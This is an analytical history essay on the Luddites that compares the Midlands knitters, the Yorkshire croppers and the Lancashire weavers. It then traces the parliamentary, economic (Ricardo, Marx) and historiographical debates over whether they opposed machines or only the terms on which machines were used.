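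A worker in a mill that used shearing frames might demand better wages. In May 1812 a Gloucestershire clothier named Lewis received a letter signed "E. Lud" from Thomas Gardner, his fifteen-year-old employee. Gardner demanded better pay for the people who worked Lewis's machinery, "particuler the shearing frames", and threatened to set fire to places that had them. One boy's letter is weak evidence, but its difference from the letter to Smith is what one would expect, since Gardner and his workmates stood to gain from better wages at the mill.

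### Lancashire and Cheshire

In the cotton districts, people attacked power looms but also rioted over food and politics, often in the same crowds and the same week, so their motives are harder to separate there than elsewhere.

The weavers fairly clearly wanted to get rid of the steam looms. Informers disagreed about how far radicals had infiltrated the weavers' committees, but they agreed that the weavers were "determined to do away with those steam looms". On 19 April 1812 someone signing as "General Justice" gave the Stockport manufacturer Thomas Garside seven days to remove his dressing machines, which prepared yarn for weaving on power looms. The writer said he had thought of burning the factory but did not want to hurt the other "Industrious Masters" who rented parts of it. He said he did not wish to injure Garside himself either, but he was determined to destroy both dressing machines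 and steam looms, "Let Who Will be the Owners".

No Midlands letter is like this. The knitters judged a frame by the wages its owner paid and the goods he made with it, whereas General Justice politely objected to adoption altogether, whoever the owner was and however he behaved.

The crowds' targets were more mixed than those in the letter. On 8 April, reformers in Manchester wrecked the Exchange while protesting against the government, and some of them went on to attack a mill in Newton Street that was said to contain objectionable machinery. On 13 April, Stockport spinners joined colliers and carters in seizing food at Macclesfield. The next day a crowd went round the power-loom factories breaking windows, and about three thousand people forced their way into Goodair's mill at Edgley, destroyed the looms and cut up the unfinished cloth. In the following days, two men dressed as women,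 who called themselves "General Ludd's wives", led workers round the district, attacking factory owners' property and demanding food and money at the houses they passed.

At Middleton, on 20 April, a crowd fired into Daniel Burton's power-loom factory. The defenders shot back and killed five of them by Randall's account, or four according to the older narrative quoted in History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur*. The attackers returned the next day with an effigy of General Ludd, joined by miners carrying picks and muskets. In that fighting, troops killed two cotton workers, two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. Power looms could hardly have put the miners or the baker out of work.

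In a Manchester handbill from that spring, an anonymous writer signing himself "An Old Weaver" pointed out that colliers had been particularly active in the riots and asked them how machinery had injured them, since steam engines burned the coal they dug. The question was fair, though the handbill reads as though an employer wrote it, since it told weavers that machinery was a blessing because their small children could now earn a living. Randall's answer is that whole communities sided with the threatened trades and that bread was expensive for everyone.

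In 1808, soon after Parliament rejected a minimum wage bill, the weavers of Royton, near Oldham, issued a printed statement about their poverty. They blamed the war, which they said had ruined trade, and did not mention machinery. Four years later, a profitable power loom was a new threat to weavers who were already poor.

On 24 April rioters burned the mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton, with its 170 steam looms. Soldiers had come to protect it that morning but left when they found nobody there. Burton's firm announced that it would stop using its looms, reportedly because no insurer would cover the losses. The weavers had thus stopped the looms at two factories, but Randall finds that they won no concessions on the use of power looms.

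How an employer could make himself safer depended on where he lived. A Nottingham hosier could sign a price list, but a dresser near Huddersfield had to take down his shearing frames, and a Stockport manufacturer his power looms. According to an EBSCO encyclopedia entry, the popular idea of Luddites as opponents of new industry strictly applies only to Yorkshire, because the machines broken in Nottingham were of Elizabethan design. This is right about Nottingham, with some reservation for the wide frame, but it overlooks the power looms. In two of the three regions, the Luddites were mostly trying to keep a machine out.

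### Inventors and machine-makers

None of this amounts to opposing invention, which would have meant pursuing the people who designed and built the machines, though at least two inventors did lose property to Luddite crowds.

William Radcliffe of Stockport had invented and patented the dressing machine that General Justice ordered Garside to remove. On the night of 20 March 1812 men broke the windows of his power-loom factory and threw in lighted torches, but somebody put the fire out before it spread. On 14 April a crowd broke his windows again, but they also broke the windows of other power-loom factories and destroyed the furniture in Peter Marsland's house. Radcliffe suffered no more than men who had only bought their machines, so he was probably a target for using power looms rather than for his invention.

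Randall describes repeated raids on owners of shearing frames but none on a maker, though the makers would have been easy to find. The best known were the brothers Enoch and James Taylor, blacksmiths at Marsden. By local tradition, the croppers called their sledgehammers "Enoch" because the Taylors' forge made both the hammers and the frames. Croppers murdered Horsfall, who used the frames at his mill, also at Marsden, but seem to have joked about Enoch Taylor. Some attack on a maker may have gone unrecorded, but a campaign against them would surely have left traces in the Home Office papers, which record even the theft of a pistol.

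John Heathcoat had invented and patented a machine for making bobbin net, a kind of lace, and had a factory full of these machines at Loughborough. Just after midnight on the night of 28 June 1816, more than a hundred men surrounded the building. About twenty went in, most with blackened faces. They shot and wounded a guard and made the workmen lie face down on the floor. In about forty minutes they broke every frame in the factory, and they burned some of the lace.

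The Victorian Web presents the raid on Heathcoat and Boden's Loughborough lace factory as an attack on "the inventor of the bobbin-net machine himself". It also says the rioters arrived on "one bright sunny day", so it is not very reliable. Luddite Bicentenary's *29th June 1816* (2016) transcribes a letter that the solicitor Lockett wrote to the Home Secretary the morning after the raid. Lockett explained that Heathcoat and his partner Boden had cut their workmen's wages about six weeks earlier, and that Mr Lacy, who owned the only other lace factory in Loughborough, had done the same. A week before the attack, threats frightened Lacy into raising his men's pay again. Heathcoat and Boden kept theirs down, Lockett wrote, "and they have suffered".

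Heathcoat's and Lacy's factories were in the same town and the same trade, and both had cut wages. Russell names "Heathcote & Lacey" as the holders of the 1809 patent on the Loughborough machine, so Lacy was probably using the same invention. Raising wages protected Lacy, at least until the date of Lockett's letter, which it would not have done if the attackers had wanted the invention destroyed. This suggests that their dispute with Heathcoat was over wages rather than his machine.

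Other motives may have played a part. Lockett reported that at least seventy of the raiders were notorious frame-breakers from the Nottingham area, who had nothing directly to gain from wages in Loughborough. Some of them may have had their own reasons to dislike a machine that made lace more cheaply. But Lockett was sure that many of Heathcoat's own workmen, who needed the machines for their living, had helped. A history from the University of Nottingham suggests that someone recruited the gang after the wage cut. EBSCO raises the possibility that competition between mill owners contributed to the raid.

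In *Afterword*, an essay on the Loughborough raid and the Derbyshire rising that followed, Katrina Navickas puts the wage cut at a third and mentions a rumour that Heathcoat was about to move production to Devon. After the attack he moved to Tiverton, in Devon, and the Loughborough lace makers lost the work altogether.

Luddites destroyed other lace frames besides Heathcoat's that month. On 9 June, in the first Luddite action in Nottinghamshire since September 1814, armed men broke into William Wright's workshop at New Radford and demolished twelve point-net frames, as Luddite Bicentenary's *9th June 1816* (2016) records from a newspaper. Point net was a different kind of lace from Heathcoat's, so his invention cannot explain that raid.

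The authorities hanged James Towle for the Loughborough attack on 20 November 1816 and six more men on 17 April 1817.

### How many frames

Nobody kept a complete count of the machines the Luddites broke. The most precise figure is 624 frames by the end of February 1812, which Russell quotes without giving its source. It is believable because the *Nottingham Journal* reported nearly a hundred broken in a single week around the end of January. Timewise Traveller, a popular history site, puts the number of knitting machines at more than a thousand. Both figures could be right, because frame-breaking continued after February 1812 and resumed in 1814 and 1816, but there is less evidence for the higher one.

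Sources disagree on how many frames were broken even in single raids. For Loughborough, Lockett's letter, written the next day, gives about 53, which is the safest figure. The University of Nottingham gives 54, and History of Information's *Trial of James Towle* gives 55. The Victorian Web and Russell both give 37, and both put the number of men executed at eight, while Navickas puts it at seven. Russell also misdates the attack to 1846.

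Yorkshire and Lancashire have no comparable totals. Raids there usually destroyed a few shearing frames, though the one at Westhoughton destroyed 170 looms.

The losses were small next to the size of the knitting trade. The 624 frames lost would be less than one in twenty even of the stocking frames of 1750, before the trade's later growth. None of these counts separates wide frames from standard ones, or frames working at full price from frames working below it, so we cannot tell whether George Ball's workshop was a rare mistake or whether the frame-breakers often ignored their own rules.

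## How Parliament, economists and Marx answered, 1812 to 1867

*The Frame Breaking Act*, which became law on 20 March 1812, prescribed death for anyone who wilfully destroyed a frame used for making stockings or lace, cut up the work on it, or broke into a building meaning to do either. The Act took no account of which frames the Luddites broke or why, so a wide frame making cut-ups had the same protection as a standard frame working at full price. It also covered mills that prepared or spun yarn for these trades, but not shearing frames or power looms. The new death penalty therefore mainly protected machines in the one region where the workers wanted to go on using them.

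The Act was due to expire on 1 March 1814. No one seems to have been sentenced to death under it, because judges preferred older laws. In December 1813 the government proposed replacing the death penalty with transportation for life. Hansard's *Frame Breakers' Bill* records one member's objection that the disturbances had already stopped. Parliament passed the change anyway and brought back the death penalty in 1817.

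### Byron and the Lords

The House of Lords debated the bill on 27 February 1812. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Lord Chancellor traced the attacks to a "mistaken notion" that new machinery hurt the workers, and said that "all these improvements contributed to their advantage". The Earl of Lauderdale opposed the death penalty but agreed with him about machines. Lauderdale said that after every improvement the trade soon needed more labour than before.

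Neither man mentioned piece rates, apprentices or payment in goods, which were what the knitters had complained about. The Commons did know something about payment in goods. On 25 February, according to Hansard, a Mr J. Smith told the House that only the lower sort of Nottingham masters paid this way, and that he had not meant to criticise the wealthier ones.

The poet Lord Byron, whose home county was Nottinghamshire, made his first speech in the Lords against the bill. In a letter two days earlier, quoted in King's Collections' *Britannia*, he told Lord Holland that Holland might think him "half a frame-breaker".

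Byron spent most of the speech attacking the government for answering hunger with soldiers and the gallows. He blamed the distress on eighteen years of war, and said Parliament was about to value a man's life at "something less than the price of a stocking-frame". With one kind of frame, he said, "one man performed the work of many", the others lost their jobs, and the goods were so poor that nobody in Britain would buy them. He allowed that such frames might not have harmed the workers when trade was good, but said they made things worse when stock was rotting in warehouses.

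Byron was the Luddites' most famous defender but not a reliable guide to what they wanted. The complaint about quality came from the knitters, but the rest of his account is closer to what the croppers said, since he described men replaced by a machine and left out the falling rates, the frame rents and the charter. His anonymous *Ode to the Framers of the Frame Bill*, which the *Morning Chronicle* printed four days later, even calls the men weavers. It suggests with heavy sarcasm that the government "hang them in clusters round each Manufactory".

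The bill's opponents mostly asked for an inquiry into the workers' grievances. In the Commons a week earlier, as Hansard's *Frame Work Bill* records, Mr Hutchinson had compared the frame-breakers to the Whiteboys, Irish peasants who rebelled after 1760 when landlords turned ploughland into pasture. He argued that redress, not severity, had ended that rising. The Lords refused even to adjourn the debate, by 32 votes to 17.

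### The knitters' own bill

While Parliament was making frame-breaking a capital crime, the knitters were asking it to regulate their trade. Their leader was Gravener Henson, a Nottingham lace worker. In 1811 he had tried and failed to prosecute four hosiers under the Combination Acts, which in theory forbade employers as well as workers to combine. In 1812 he and the United Committee of Framework Knitters spent more than five months lobbying for a bill to prevent "Frauds and Abuses" in framework knitting and in how hosiers paid for the work.

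The bill put the demands that Ned Ludd had made from Sherwood Forest into lawful form. One part covered pay and another the quality of goods. Nobody who spoke against it in the Lords said it would ban any machine.

A Commons committee at first heard almost nobody but the knitters and favoured much of the bill, but then it heard the hosiers. In its second report, reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary's *The second Parliamentary report into the Framework-knitters petitions is released* (2012), the committee accepted that workmen suffered various deductions from their pay. But it doubted that any law could stop this, and thought that trade should as far as possible "find its own level". It recommended dropping certain clauses on hosiery, adding rules to improve the quality of lace, and letting the whole law lapse in early 1815 unless Parliament renewed it.

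The Lords rejected even this version of the bill in one afternoon, on 24 July. Their debate appears in Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012). Lauderdale, who spoke first, argued that a minimum rate of pay would hurt the workmen, because when trade was slack the masters would dismiss them instead of paying it. He also said that banning a cheap article that people wanted to buy, merely because somebody thought it badly made, was like banning worsted stockings so that everyone would have to wear silk. He did not name the article, but if the Commons had followed its committee's advice about hosiery, it was probably a kind of lace.

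The objection about pay was serious, and it at least addressed the bill. With foreign markets closed, a price list could not have created demand for the stockings. But the knitters' difficulty in 1811 had been that many hosiers agreed to pay the old prices and others then undersold them. A legal minimum would have bound the underselling hosiers too, and Lauderdale did not discuss that.

Two other peers defended machinery itself, which the knitters had not opposed. Lord Liverpool, now prime minister, recommended "laisser faire" and reminded the House that Britain owed its commercial superiority to machinery. Lord Holland said he had visited countries where machinery had flourished until the "meddling policy of legislation" destroyed it. Holland and Lauderdale, who had both spoken in February against hanging men for breaking frames, helped in July to reject the knitters' bill, which offered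 a legal alternative to frame-breaking.

Henson kept trying. Another Frame-work Knitters Bill came before both Houses in 1819, and in the 1820s he campaigned for a law to protect workers' organisations. The authorities had suspected him of being Ned Ludd and held him for seven months in 1817. Historians still disagree about whether he had anything to do with the frame-breakers. He does not seem to have disliked machines. In 1833 he joined lace manufacturers in trying to stop the export of lace-making machinery to France, so that England could keep its advantage.

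### The ferrymen and the bridge

The manufacturers' side argued for machinery to the public as well as in Parliament. "An Old Weaver", who had asked the colliers how machines could possibly injure them, ended his handbill with a story about the New Bridge over the Thames (text in the National Archives' *Fellow Weavers*). Before it was built, travellers either went miles out of their way or paid for a ferry that wind, tide and nervous horses often delayed. The bridge saved thousands of people this trouble, "Yet the ferry-men had the impudence to make a riot!"

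The writer admitted that a few people might lose work, but he thought that everybody else's gain outweighed their loss ("what right have those few to complain?"). He also thought that most of the losers would gain, since cheap thread made more work for weavers and cheap weaving made more work for spinners. The bridge suits his argument because no change in its terms of use could have given the ferrymen their trade back, so they could only have wanted no bridge. The comparison is fair for the Lancashire weavers, who wanted the steam looms gone, but the knitters were asking for something more like a rule about the bridge's tolls.

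William Cobbett, the best-known radical journalist in England, sided with the workers in politics but agreed with the handbill about machines. In his "Letter to the Luddites" of November 1816, which Griffin quotes, he wrote that "there cannot be any solid opposition" to the use of machinery. He argued that an employer who saved on wages would spend the money on wages somewhere else, and that the country would produce more of everything.

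By July 1831 Cobbett had changed his mind about threshing machines, which farm labourers had broken across southern England the year before in the Swing riots. He now argued that the machines did not pay, and that men who would otherwise be "doing useless work with half a belly-full" should thresh the corn by hand. He objected to using the machines on farms that had men to spare, not to machinery in general.

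The claim that cheap thread made work for weavers was true for a time. Marx cites a report that around 1800 a weaving family of four adults, with two children winding thread, could earn £4 a week working ten hours a day, because machine-spun yarn had become plentiful. The high earnings drew more people into weaving. Then the power loom took over their work, and some families were left on twopence-halfpenny a day. The Old Weaver promised in 1812 that improved weaving would bring more work. It brought more work for spinners, but hundreds of thousands of handloom weavers were ruined over the next few decades.

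### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the time, had also believed that money saved by a machine would go on employing people. If a new machine quadrupled the output of stockings while demand only doubled, he thought, the hosiers would dismiss some knitters, but the owner of the capital that had paid them would use it to hire people for something else. In 1821 he withdrew this opinion in a new chapter, "On Machinery", in the third edition of his main work, *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He concluded there that replacing human labour with machinery was "often very injurious" to labourers.

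He used an example to prove that it was possible. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other necessaries. Over the year he pays his workers £13,000 in wages, which they spend on the food and necessaries, and they produce new goods worth £15,000. He keeps £2,000 of this as his ten per cent profit and starts the next year with the same £20,000.

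Then one year he sets half the men to building a machine.

| | Before the machine | While half the men build it | With the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine built | none | £7,500 | none |
| Capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

Nobody loses a job during the year the machine is built, because both halves of the workforce get their wages. At the end of that year, the capitalist has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of goods. He still takes his £2,000 profit out of the goods, which leaves £5,500 to pay workers. He is as rich as before, because £7,000 of buildings, £7,500 of machine and £5,500 of goods come to £20,000. But at the old wages he can now employ fewer than half as many men.

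Ricardo explained this by separating two quantities that he had previously assumed would rise together. Gross produce is everything made, including what the workers live on, and net produce is the part left for profit and rent. The capitalist cares about net produce, while the workers depend on gross produce. In the example, gross produce halves and net produce stays at £2,000, which will buy more than before if the machine makes goods cheaper.

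In 1821, Ricardo wrote that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error". Nine years earlier, the Lord Chancellor had told the Lords that this belief was a mistake.

Ricardo's example supports an objection to adopting a machine, but not an objection only to the terms on which it is used. The men lose their jobs because the capitalist has put the money for their wages into a machine, and better pay for the people who work it would not bring those jobs back. The same harm can occur without machinery. Ricardo added that a farmer could make fifty labourers redundant by giving their food to horses.

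Ricardo did not conclude that governments should hold machinery back. He explained that he had assumed a sudden invention that everyone took up at once, whereas inventions came gradually and mostly absorbed new savings, not the money already paying wages. He also argued that cheaper goods would let capitalists save more, and that their savings would soon employ as many people as before.

His other reason was foreign competition. Machinery "could never be safely discouraged in a State", he wrote, because owners would take their capital to countries that allowed it to earn more. Machinery reduced the demand for labour, but capital sent abroad employed nobody at home. A country that refused machines would also pay more for its imports, because it would be trading goods that took two days' labour to make for foreign goods that took one.

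Some governments that banned the ribbon loom had already met a version of this problem, when smugglers brought in ribbons from towns that still used it. Ricardo's argument works only if capital can move abroad and other countries will accept it, and he took both for granted. The argument also applies to a law that raised machine workers' pay, because it would reduce the owner's net revenue and so give him the same reason to leave, though a weaker one. Anyone who fully accepts the argument therefore has a reason to oppose the knitters' bill as well as the croppers' demands.

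Nassau Senior retold the example in his *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* in 1830, and *Ricardo on machinery* (Freni and Salvadori, 2019) lists Friedrich Hayek, John Hicks and Paul Samuelson among the later economists who took it up.

### Marx on the Luddites

Marx admired Ricardo for changing his mind in public, and in 1867 he used Ricardo's chapter in his own account of machinery in *Capital*. That account contains the best-known statement of the distinction. "It took both time and experience", he wrote, before workers learned to distinguish between "machinery and its employment by capital", and to attack how their employers used the machines rather than the machines themselves.

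This sentence comes directly after his description of the Luddites, his example of workers who had not yet learned the distinction. People who now say that the Luddites opposed only the use of machines therefore credit them with an insight Marx said they lacked. He thought some workers still lacked it in his own day, and mentioned a violent outbreak by the file cutters of Sheffield in 1865.

Marx was partly wrong about the Luddites. He believed that the power loom was the main cause of their attacks, which is true at best of Lancashire and Cheshire. The Midlands knitters were already choosing which frames to break by the piece rates their owners paid, and their predecessors in London had broken masters' frames in disputes over apprentices a century earlier. On the next page Marx noted that workers who dispute wages take the industry for granted, but he did not see that this described the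 first Luddites.

The idea that workers learned over time to distinguish machines from their use does not fit the events of 1812 very well either. The croppers had spent years fighting machines in strikes, courts and Parliament, yet it was the knitters who acted on something like that distinction. The two groups differed because the knitters' machines left them jobs and the croppers' machines did not.

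Marx also meant something different by "use" than the knitters did. The knitters wanted hosiers to pay the agreed price and employ apprenticed men, but accepted that they would remain hosiers. For Marx, a hosier who met these demands would still have been using machinery as capital.

### Bill Sikes and the knife

Marx defended the distinction most fully when he attacked what he called the theory of compensation, Ricardo's old opinion that a machine frees enough capital to re-employ the workers it displaces. In Marx's example, a carpet manufacturer pays 100 men £30 a year each, then dismisses 50 and spends their £1,500 in wages on a machine. This frees no capital, because the money is now in the machine. If the machine had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would employ at most 16 of the 50. Making the machine does give work to mechanics, but its price also has to cover materials and their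 employer's profit, and the mechanics are idle again until the machine wears out or someone else buys one.

Marx wrote that machinery as such "is not responsible" for cutting workers off from their living, since society has at least as much food and clothing after the machine arrives as before. In itself, he argued, machinery shortens the working day and lightens labour, but capital uses it to lengthen the day and make the work more intense.

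Marx complained that economists reasoned that if machinery as such did not cause the misery, the misery was not real, or was only a "temporary inconvenience". He said that because they could not imagine machinery being used except by capital, they treated everyone who criticised the capitalist's use of it as an enemy of machinery and of progress.

Here Marx has Bill Sikes, the murderer in Charles Dickens's *Oliver Twist*, address a jury. Sikes admits that a commercial traveller's throat has been cut, but blames the knife. He asks whether the jury would abolish the knife for such a temporary inconvenience, when knives are useful in farming, in surgery and at dinner. Without the knife, he says, everyone would be back in barbarism.

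The joke is that Sikes answers a murder charge by showing that knives are useful, which is true but irrelevant. Liverpool did much the same in July 1812 when he answered a bill about pay and quality by praising machinery. Friedberg's "Luddite idea" may be another case when the person he is answering only wants better terms.

But the comparison does not fit every critic. The croppers did want to get rid of shearing frames, so pointing out what the frames were good for was a relevant reply to them, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

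### Machines made to break strikes

The knife is also a convenient example because nobody invented knives for cutting the throats of commercial travellers. But some pages earlier in *Capital*, Marx had claimed that one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 for the "sole purpose" of giving capital "weapons against the revolts of the working-class". He put the self-acting mule first among them.

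The mule was a machine for spinning cotton. Its long carriage of spindles rolled out to stretch and twist the thread, then rolled back to wind it up. For a long time a skilled man had to push the carriage back in himself, and because these men were hard to replace, they were powerful in a strike. The self-acting mule moved the carriage by power. Andrew Ure, who wrote a book praising the factory system, reported that the new machine let mill owners discharge most of the men and keep the adolescents and children. He called it a creation "destined to restore order among the industrious classes".

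Marx also cited James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who told a government commission that he had brought in self-acting machine tools because of the engineers' strikes of 1851, and that they had allowed him to cut his workforce of grown men from 1,500 to 750. Another of Marx's examples was the engineer William Fairbairn, who found several new uses for machinery after strikes in his own workshops.

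This evidence shows that strikes led employers to look for machines, but it is weaker support for "sole purpose". Ure was writing to please mill owners. Nasmyth told the commission that his profits had risen considerably, which is a reason to buy self-acting tools with or without a strike. And by Marx's own figures, the largest burst of labour-saving in cotton was caused by the American Civil War, which cut off the supply of raw cotton. Between 1861 and 1868, British factories added 1.6 million spindles and lost about 50,000 workers.

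If Marx was even partly right about the mule, though, his own distinction is harder to maintain. He held that machinery in itself lightens labour and that the harm comes from its employment by capital. But when someone designs a machine so that an owner can do without workers who strike, capital's purpose shapes the machine before anyone uses it.

Marx could reply that an inventor's motive does not determine what his machine can do. In a mill that the spinners owned, the self-acting mule would have saved them the labour of moving the carriage, and they could all have worked shorter hours. That seems right about the mule, but the argument is harder to make for a machine whose only advantage over the old one is that it needs less skill. The workers' bargaining power came from their skill, and whoever owned the machine would no longer need that skill.

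A spinner in the 1830s could therefore have had a complaint that didn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of objection. He might have welcomed better spinning machines and been willing to work them at a fair rate, but still objected that engineers were designing this one to defeat his union. The design of machines became a political question in its own right in the twentieth century, but readers of *Capital* could already have made this objection.

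## Historians and critics of technology reconsider the distinction, since 1952

Marx thought the Luddites had not yet learned to tell machinery from its use by employers. Eric Hobsbawm (1952), also a Marxist, came close to the opposite conclusion in *The machine breakers*. He was answering historians who still saw machine-breaking as blind anger. One of them had recently called Luddism a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie", French for a peasant revolt.

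### Two kinds of machine-breaking

Hobsbawm distinguished two kinds of wrecking. In the first, which he called "collective bargaining by riot", workers had nothing against the machines and broke them to pressure an employer. He put the Midlands Luddites in this group. In the second, workers opposed new machines, especially those that saved labour.

Breaking machines solved a practical problem for people who could not easily strike. Textile workers lived scattered across villages, had no strike fund and had to worry that someone hungrier would take their work, but nobody could take over a broken frame. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham reported that the knitters were striking against the firm of J. and George Ray. Most of the Rays' men owned their own frames, so they could stop production by refusing to work. Most other hosiers rented out the frames, and the clerk thought that destroying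 these was perhaps the most effective way to coerce those hosiers. Whether knitters went on strike or broke frames could therefore depend on who owned the frames, regardless of their design.

The same logic explains why crowds often attacked things that were not machines. In 1738 weavers at Melksham, in Wiltshire, cut the threads in looms belonging to a Mr Coulthurst because he had lowered his prices. Where wool and cloth were expensive, spoiling them could hurt an employer more than breaking a loom.

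Hobsbawm then argued that even the workers who did oppose new machines objected "not to the machine as such" but to anything that threatened them with unemployment or the loss of their usual standard of living, including their freedom and dignity. The Spitalfields weavers, for example, attacked labour-saving looms in 1675, people wearing printed calico in 1719, and immigrants working below the usual rate in 1736. In the 1760s they wrecked looms because employers were cutting rates. Printers made little trouble over power presses after 1815 but fought the later typesetting machines, which threatened to downgrade them.

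This argument is persuasive about motives, but it relies too heavily on the words "as such". The croppers also wanted to keep their jobs, and only removing the shearing frames would have let them. If opposing a machine because it will put you out of work does not count as opposing the machine, then hardly anyone has ever opposed one, and we learn little about the Luddites in particular from the claim that they didn't. Asking what would have ended the objection, and not only what motivated it, separates the croppers from the knitters.

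Hobsbawm had a better example from Lancashire. In the riots of 1778 to 1780, crowds spared spinning jennies with twenty-four spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Thirty years before the Luddites, they accepted an invention but refused one application of it. Hobsbawm warned against reading too much into this, since the rioters were a long way from understanding the economic system they were about to face. Because a jenny's size largely determined where people could use it, their rule about use became a rule about design, based on the number of spindles.

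Hobsbawm wrote that once an industry was fully mechanised, trade unions mostly stopped trying to keep machines out and tried to "capture" them for members on union wages and conditions. He dated this change to the 1840s in some places and to the mid-1890s more generally. It gives some support to Marx's idea that workers learned with time to distinguish between machines and their use, though the unions were also making the best of a fight they had lost.

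### Custom, law and the workers' own reasons

E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) did more than any other book for the Luddites' reputation. In its preface, Thompson wrote that he wanted to rescue the "Luddite cropper", among others, from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He granted that such people's hostility to the new industrialism "may have been backward-looking", but he argued that their aspirations made sense in terms of their own experience and that historians should not judge people only by whether they won.

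Thompson's defence therefore does not depend on the corrected account. Someone who follows him can admit that the croppers wanted the shearing frames gone and still take their side. Many recent admirers have made their own position harder to defend by insisting that the Luddites did not object to machines.

He explained Luddism mainly by the loss of legal protection. Navickas's *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812* quotes his description of it as the "crisis point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation". He meant the moment when Parliament scrapped the old laws protecting workers and imposed free-market economics on people who did not want it. The explanation fits the woollen trade best, since Parliament had repealed its statutes only three years before the croppers began breaking frames.

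Navickas distrusts any single explanation and prefers to look at particular places. Her best evidence is the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a tenant farmer near Wakefield. In April 1812 his neighbours were taking down their threshing machines because they expected the Luddites to destroy them. Tomlinson thought this foolish because it would put the idea into people's heads, and he did not believe any local farm worker was out of a job. He sat up one night with a loaded gun to guard his grain stacks, and on 3 May he noted that he had run his machine for two days that week without anyone harming it. A week later somebody did burn a threshing machine at Soothill, a few miles away, and the fire reported at Birstall may have been the same one. Still, Navickas concludes that the farmers themselves seem to have spread the fear. Part of the Luddites' reputation for hating machines in general may have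 started as a guess by worried owners.

Historians also argued about whether machine-breakers had thought about machinery or only reacted to it. Maxine Berg had complained that social historians studied the riots separately from the economists' debate about machinery. Griffin thinks her complaint implied that the rioters had no deep ideas of their own, and that Randall's *The philosophy of Luddism* (1986) successfully answered it. Randall stresses that textile workers fought for decades to defend customary rules about wages and apprenticeship. They had a view of how their trades should run and could judge a machine by it.

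Despite his title, Randall studied woollen workers in the West of England between about 1790 and 1809, who were not Luddites. The scribblers and shearmen among them mostly wanted the new machines kept out. A considered philosophy could therefore give people a reason to refuse machinery, as well as to accept it on fair terms.

Binfield concludes that the Luddites were not "universally technophobes" and that machines were "simply the most accessible targets" for anger about wages, hunger and lost trade. The attacks stopped after the government lifted its restrictions on trade with Napoleon's Europe, food prices fell somewhat and some employers made concessions. If machinery alone had been the main cause, he argues, the attacks should have continued. But Binfield also lists soldiers and spies among the reasons they ended, so the Luddites may also have stopped because they were defeated.

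Griffin's survey of attacks from 1675 to 1830 includes an example that fits badly with the idea that people feared novelty. After the Swing riots, labourers used to harvesting with sickles broke scythes, which are very old hand tools but quicker than sickles. He concludes that a device's complexity hardly mattered and that the change in their work provoked people. That seems right, though the labourers were not asking for better pay to use scythes.

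### The objection that the Luddites were a protected elite

In *Against the Luddites*, Gyges wants to stop critics of AI from claiming the Luddites as ancestors. The essay describes the Luddites as privileged male craftsmen defending a closed trade against women and the unskilled. Gyges relies on the Cambridge historian Richard Jones, who called them a "relatively 'elite' group" whose position the law had traditionally protected. Gyges adds that the movement never had more than a couple of thousand members, in an industry that employed a million people. The croppers would not let anyone join their trade without a seven-year apprenticeship.

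The Midlands Luddites' complaints about colts and their attacks on frames worked by women are good English evidence for part of this. Griffin adds that Lancashire mill owners received threatening letters with the same complaint about women.

Gyges writes that the Luddite movement "beat women in the streets", but the cases in the essay come from the Scottish cotton industry. In the worst case, a Glasgow firm, James Dunlop and Sons, built spinning machines small enough for women to work. Attackers waylaid and beat the women, broke into their houses at night and killed one woman's mother, and the firm had to replace the women with men. The weavers of Calton, beside Glasgow, resolved in 1810 to take no new female apprentices from outside their own families. In 1829 a national meeting of spinners tried to keep the trade for their sons, brothers and orphan nephews. In 1833, sixteen years after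 the last Luddite attack, male spinners in Calton used violence to drive women out of a mill.

Gyges may be right to treat all this as typical of the skilled textile trades, and Griffin notes that historians have hardly studied machine-breaking in Scotland. But none of this evidence shows a Luddite beating a woman for working. The one Nottingham shooting that involved women's work suggests the opposite, since the victim was a hosier who had reportedly cut two women's wages.

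Gyges also misuses Hobsbawm, claiming he acknowledged that movements like the Luddites' relied on "the natural protection of small numbers and scarce apprenticed skills". Hobsbawm was writing about men who lacked that protection, such as weavers and coalminers, and were therefore nearly always on the defensive. A better sentence to quote appears a few pages earlier, where he describes the shearmen, the West Country's croppers, as "highly skilled and organized key-men" who kept much control over the labour market.

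The elite label suits the croppers reasonably well, but it suits the knitters less, because so many of them were out of work, and it hardly suits the Lancashire handloom weavers, whose trade was overcrowded and poor. Supporters can also point out that the wider population did not treat the Luddites as a selfish minority. By Hobsbawm's account, nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on any of them, though plenty of small masters must have known who had broken their frames.

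They can also argue that apprenticeship rules protected pay as well as keeping people out. Hosiers wanted colts and women because they could pay them less, which lowered every knitter's rate. This is a fair account of the motive, but a rule that everyone should get the full price would have dealt with undercutting without excluding anyone. The knitters' declaration of January 1812 comes close to that rule, unlike the raids on women's frames a few weeks earlier.

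The objection does not refute the distinction between machines and their use, because a demand that men work the frames instead of women concerns the terms of use, just as a demand for better pay does. Gyges has shown that some of the terms the Luddites wanted were bad, and anyone who now praises the Luddites for caring about terms should say which terms they mean.

### Two ways to automate a lathe

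The historians mostly discussed how workers responded to existing machines. David Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, asked why engineers had developed one machine and dropped another. He studied machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal to shape. Traditionally, a skilled machinist operated them with cranks, levers and handles, and judged the cut by eye, ear and touch.

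A factory that makes a million identical parts can build a special machine for the job, but machine tools usually make small batches of many different parts, so an automatic one needs instructions that are easy to change. By the end of the Second World War, engineers knew how to make a motor follow signals from a tape. The hard part was getting the right instructions onto the tape, and they found two ways to do it.

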